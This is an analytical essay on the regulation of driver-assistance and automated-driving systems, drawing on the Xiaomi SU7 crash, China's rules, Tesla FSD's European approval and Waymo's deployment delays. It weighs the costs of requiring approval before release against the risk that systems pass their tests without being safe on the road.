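On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was traveling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi's timeline, the car had warned the driver about inattention 16 minutes earlier and about not holding the wheel 8 minutes earlier.

When the system detected the obstacle, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier within another one to three seconds, killing three university students. The car's last known speed was about 97 km/h.

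At 116 km/h, a driver who responds in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 106 meters and 5.6 seconds to stop. Xiaomi's timeline leaves two to four seconds, so the alert came too late for the driver to stop, though someone watching the road might have noticed the roadworks earlier.

Chinese carmakers had been competing to offer city and highway assistance under names that meant "smart driving". Some recruited thousands of owners to try unfinished versions. On April 16, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 company representatives and told them to test their systems fully and stop exaggerating. Accounts of the meeting describe much more specific limits:

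- Companies should call these features "combined assisted driving" and avoid "autonomous driving" and "smart driving"
- They should stop running beta tests with large groups of customers
- They should send out fewer updates, test each one properly and get government clearance first
- They should treat an urgent software fix for a defect as a recall

The ban addresses customer testing more directly than any other scheme here. But a company can comply by calling its software finished while still collecting data on failures and relying on owners to catch them. Whether the ban changes anything therefore depends on how much testing the authorities demand before each release. The limit on updates should also give drivers more time to learn each version.

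In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. It would require track tests, road tests and a review of company documents. Cars would have to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel and when they take their eyes off the road. For a crash like the one in Anhui, the most useful test would have the car approach a closed lane at night at full expressway speed.

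That same month, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their highway assistance might not recognize or handle some extreme situations adequately, and fixed them with an over-the-air update. The recall came less than six months after the crash, whereas NHTSA's Autopilot case took 28 months. But the correction still came after sale, even though China had approved the car.

China is also letting companies try higher levels of automation in stages. In December 2025, the government conditionally approved the first Level 3 models for use at limited speeds on selected roads. Volkswagen has since begun Level 3 testing under a permit in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

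Tesla began sending its supervised software to some cars in China on December 4, 2026. Musk had said the day before that he expected approval there within the month. If those first cars belong to customers testing the software before a wider release, the rollout will show how strictly the government enforces its own limits.

### Whether approval delays safer cars

The usual objection to prior approval is that it delays technology that could save lives. American customers first got FSD in 2020, while Dutch drivers waited until 2026. RDW's examination accounts for only about a year and a half of that wait.

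A rough calculation shows how many deaths releasing FSD 18 months earlier might have prevented or caused. About 20,000 people a year die on the EU's roads, and Tesla's 100,000 European users have about 0.04% of the EU's roughly 250 million cars. If those cars had an average share of deaths and used FSD on every trip, halving their death rate would save about four lives a year, or six over 18 months. If FSD doubled the death rate instead, the earlier release would have killed about 12 more people. With so few cars, the effect is small in both cases, and the examination helps regulators find out whether FSD makes driving safer before millions of cars use it.

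The objection is stronger for driverless services, where the evidence of a benefit is better. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, in a state with no comparable permit system. It got permission to charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco in August 2023. San Francisco's streets are harder to drive, so the company would have needed some of those three years anyway. But if Waymo's cars really have 80% fewer injury crashes, any unnecessary delay left people in more dangerous cars.

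Britain's delay may be the hardest to defend. The government will have taken more than three years to put a finished law into practice, while driverless cars build up a good record abroad. The government could reply that this record comes from American streets, and that its planned pilots allow some use sooner. Small pilots are a sensible compromise because they give the authorities local evidence before every regulation is ready.

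Requiring approval for every update can also delay fixes for dangerous faults. An authority can avoid this by letting companies restrict or switch off a feature immediately and requiring approval only for changes that let the car do more.

### Passing the tests without being safe on the road

Critics on the other side worry that approval means too little. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed Europe's official emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran, but they emitted far more pollution on the road. Nobody has accused Tesla of anything similar in its European approval. Still, driving software could pass its tests and do worse on the road without deliberate cheating, because a company that knows the test scenarios will naturally train for them.

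Rare faults are the larger problem. If RDW's 3,000 hours of testing averaged 40 km/h, they covered 120,000 km, and a fault that occurs once in a million kilometers would have had about an 11% chance of appearing. Tesla also supplied data from 1.8 million km of European driving, which would probably have included one or two cases, though someone would have had to recognize them. In the 24 million km that Dutch customers drove by June, the fault would have occurred about 24 times.

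Regulation 171 doesn't require certainty. A system "shall" meet some requirements in every relevant test, but it only "shall aim to" meet others, because conditions may prevent it. For a third group, the system "shall be designed to" do something, and assessors check this mainly by examining the company's design. This is reasonable because no set of tests could cover every street, but it makes the approval depend partly on the quality of the company's own analysis.

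The original 50% speed margin is a stronger reason to criticize the Dutch approval than any hidden fault, and finding it did not take millions of kilometers of driving. RDW examined the system for a year and a half and accepted the margin, but other governments objected. A second group of reviewers with different priorities can catch bad judgments as well as technical mistakes.

So the authority has to keep monitoring these systems after approval. RDW now requires Tesla to report every month instead of once a year, and it can investigate or impose measures. But ETSC points out that Europe has no central agency that collects and investigates crashes involving these systems, as American agencies do. If similar crashes happened in Vilnius, Rome and Utrecht, three national authorities might each see an isolated case. The United States has a national crash database but doesn't require approval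 before release. Drivers in either place would be safer with both safeguards.
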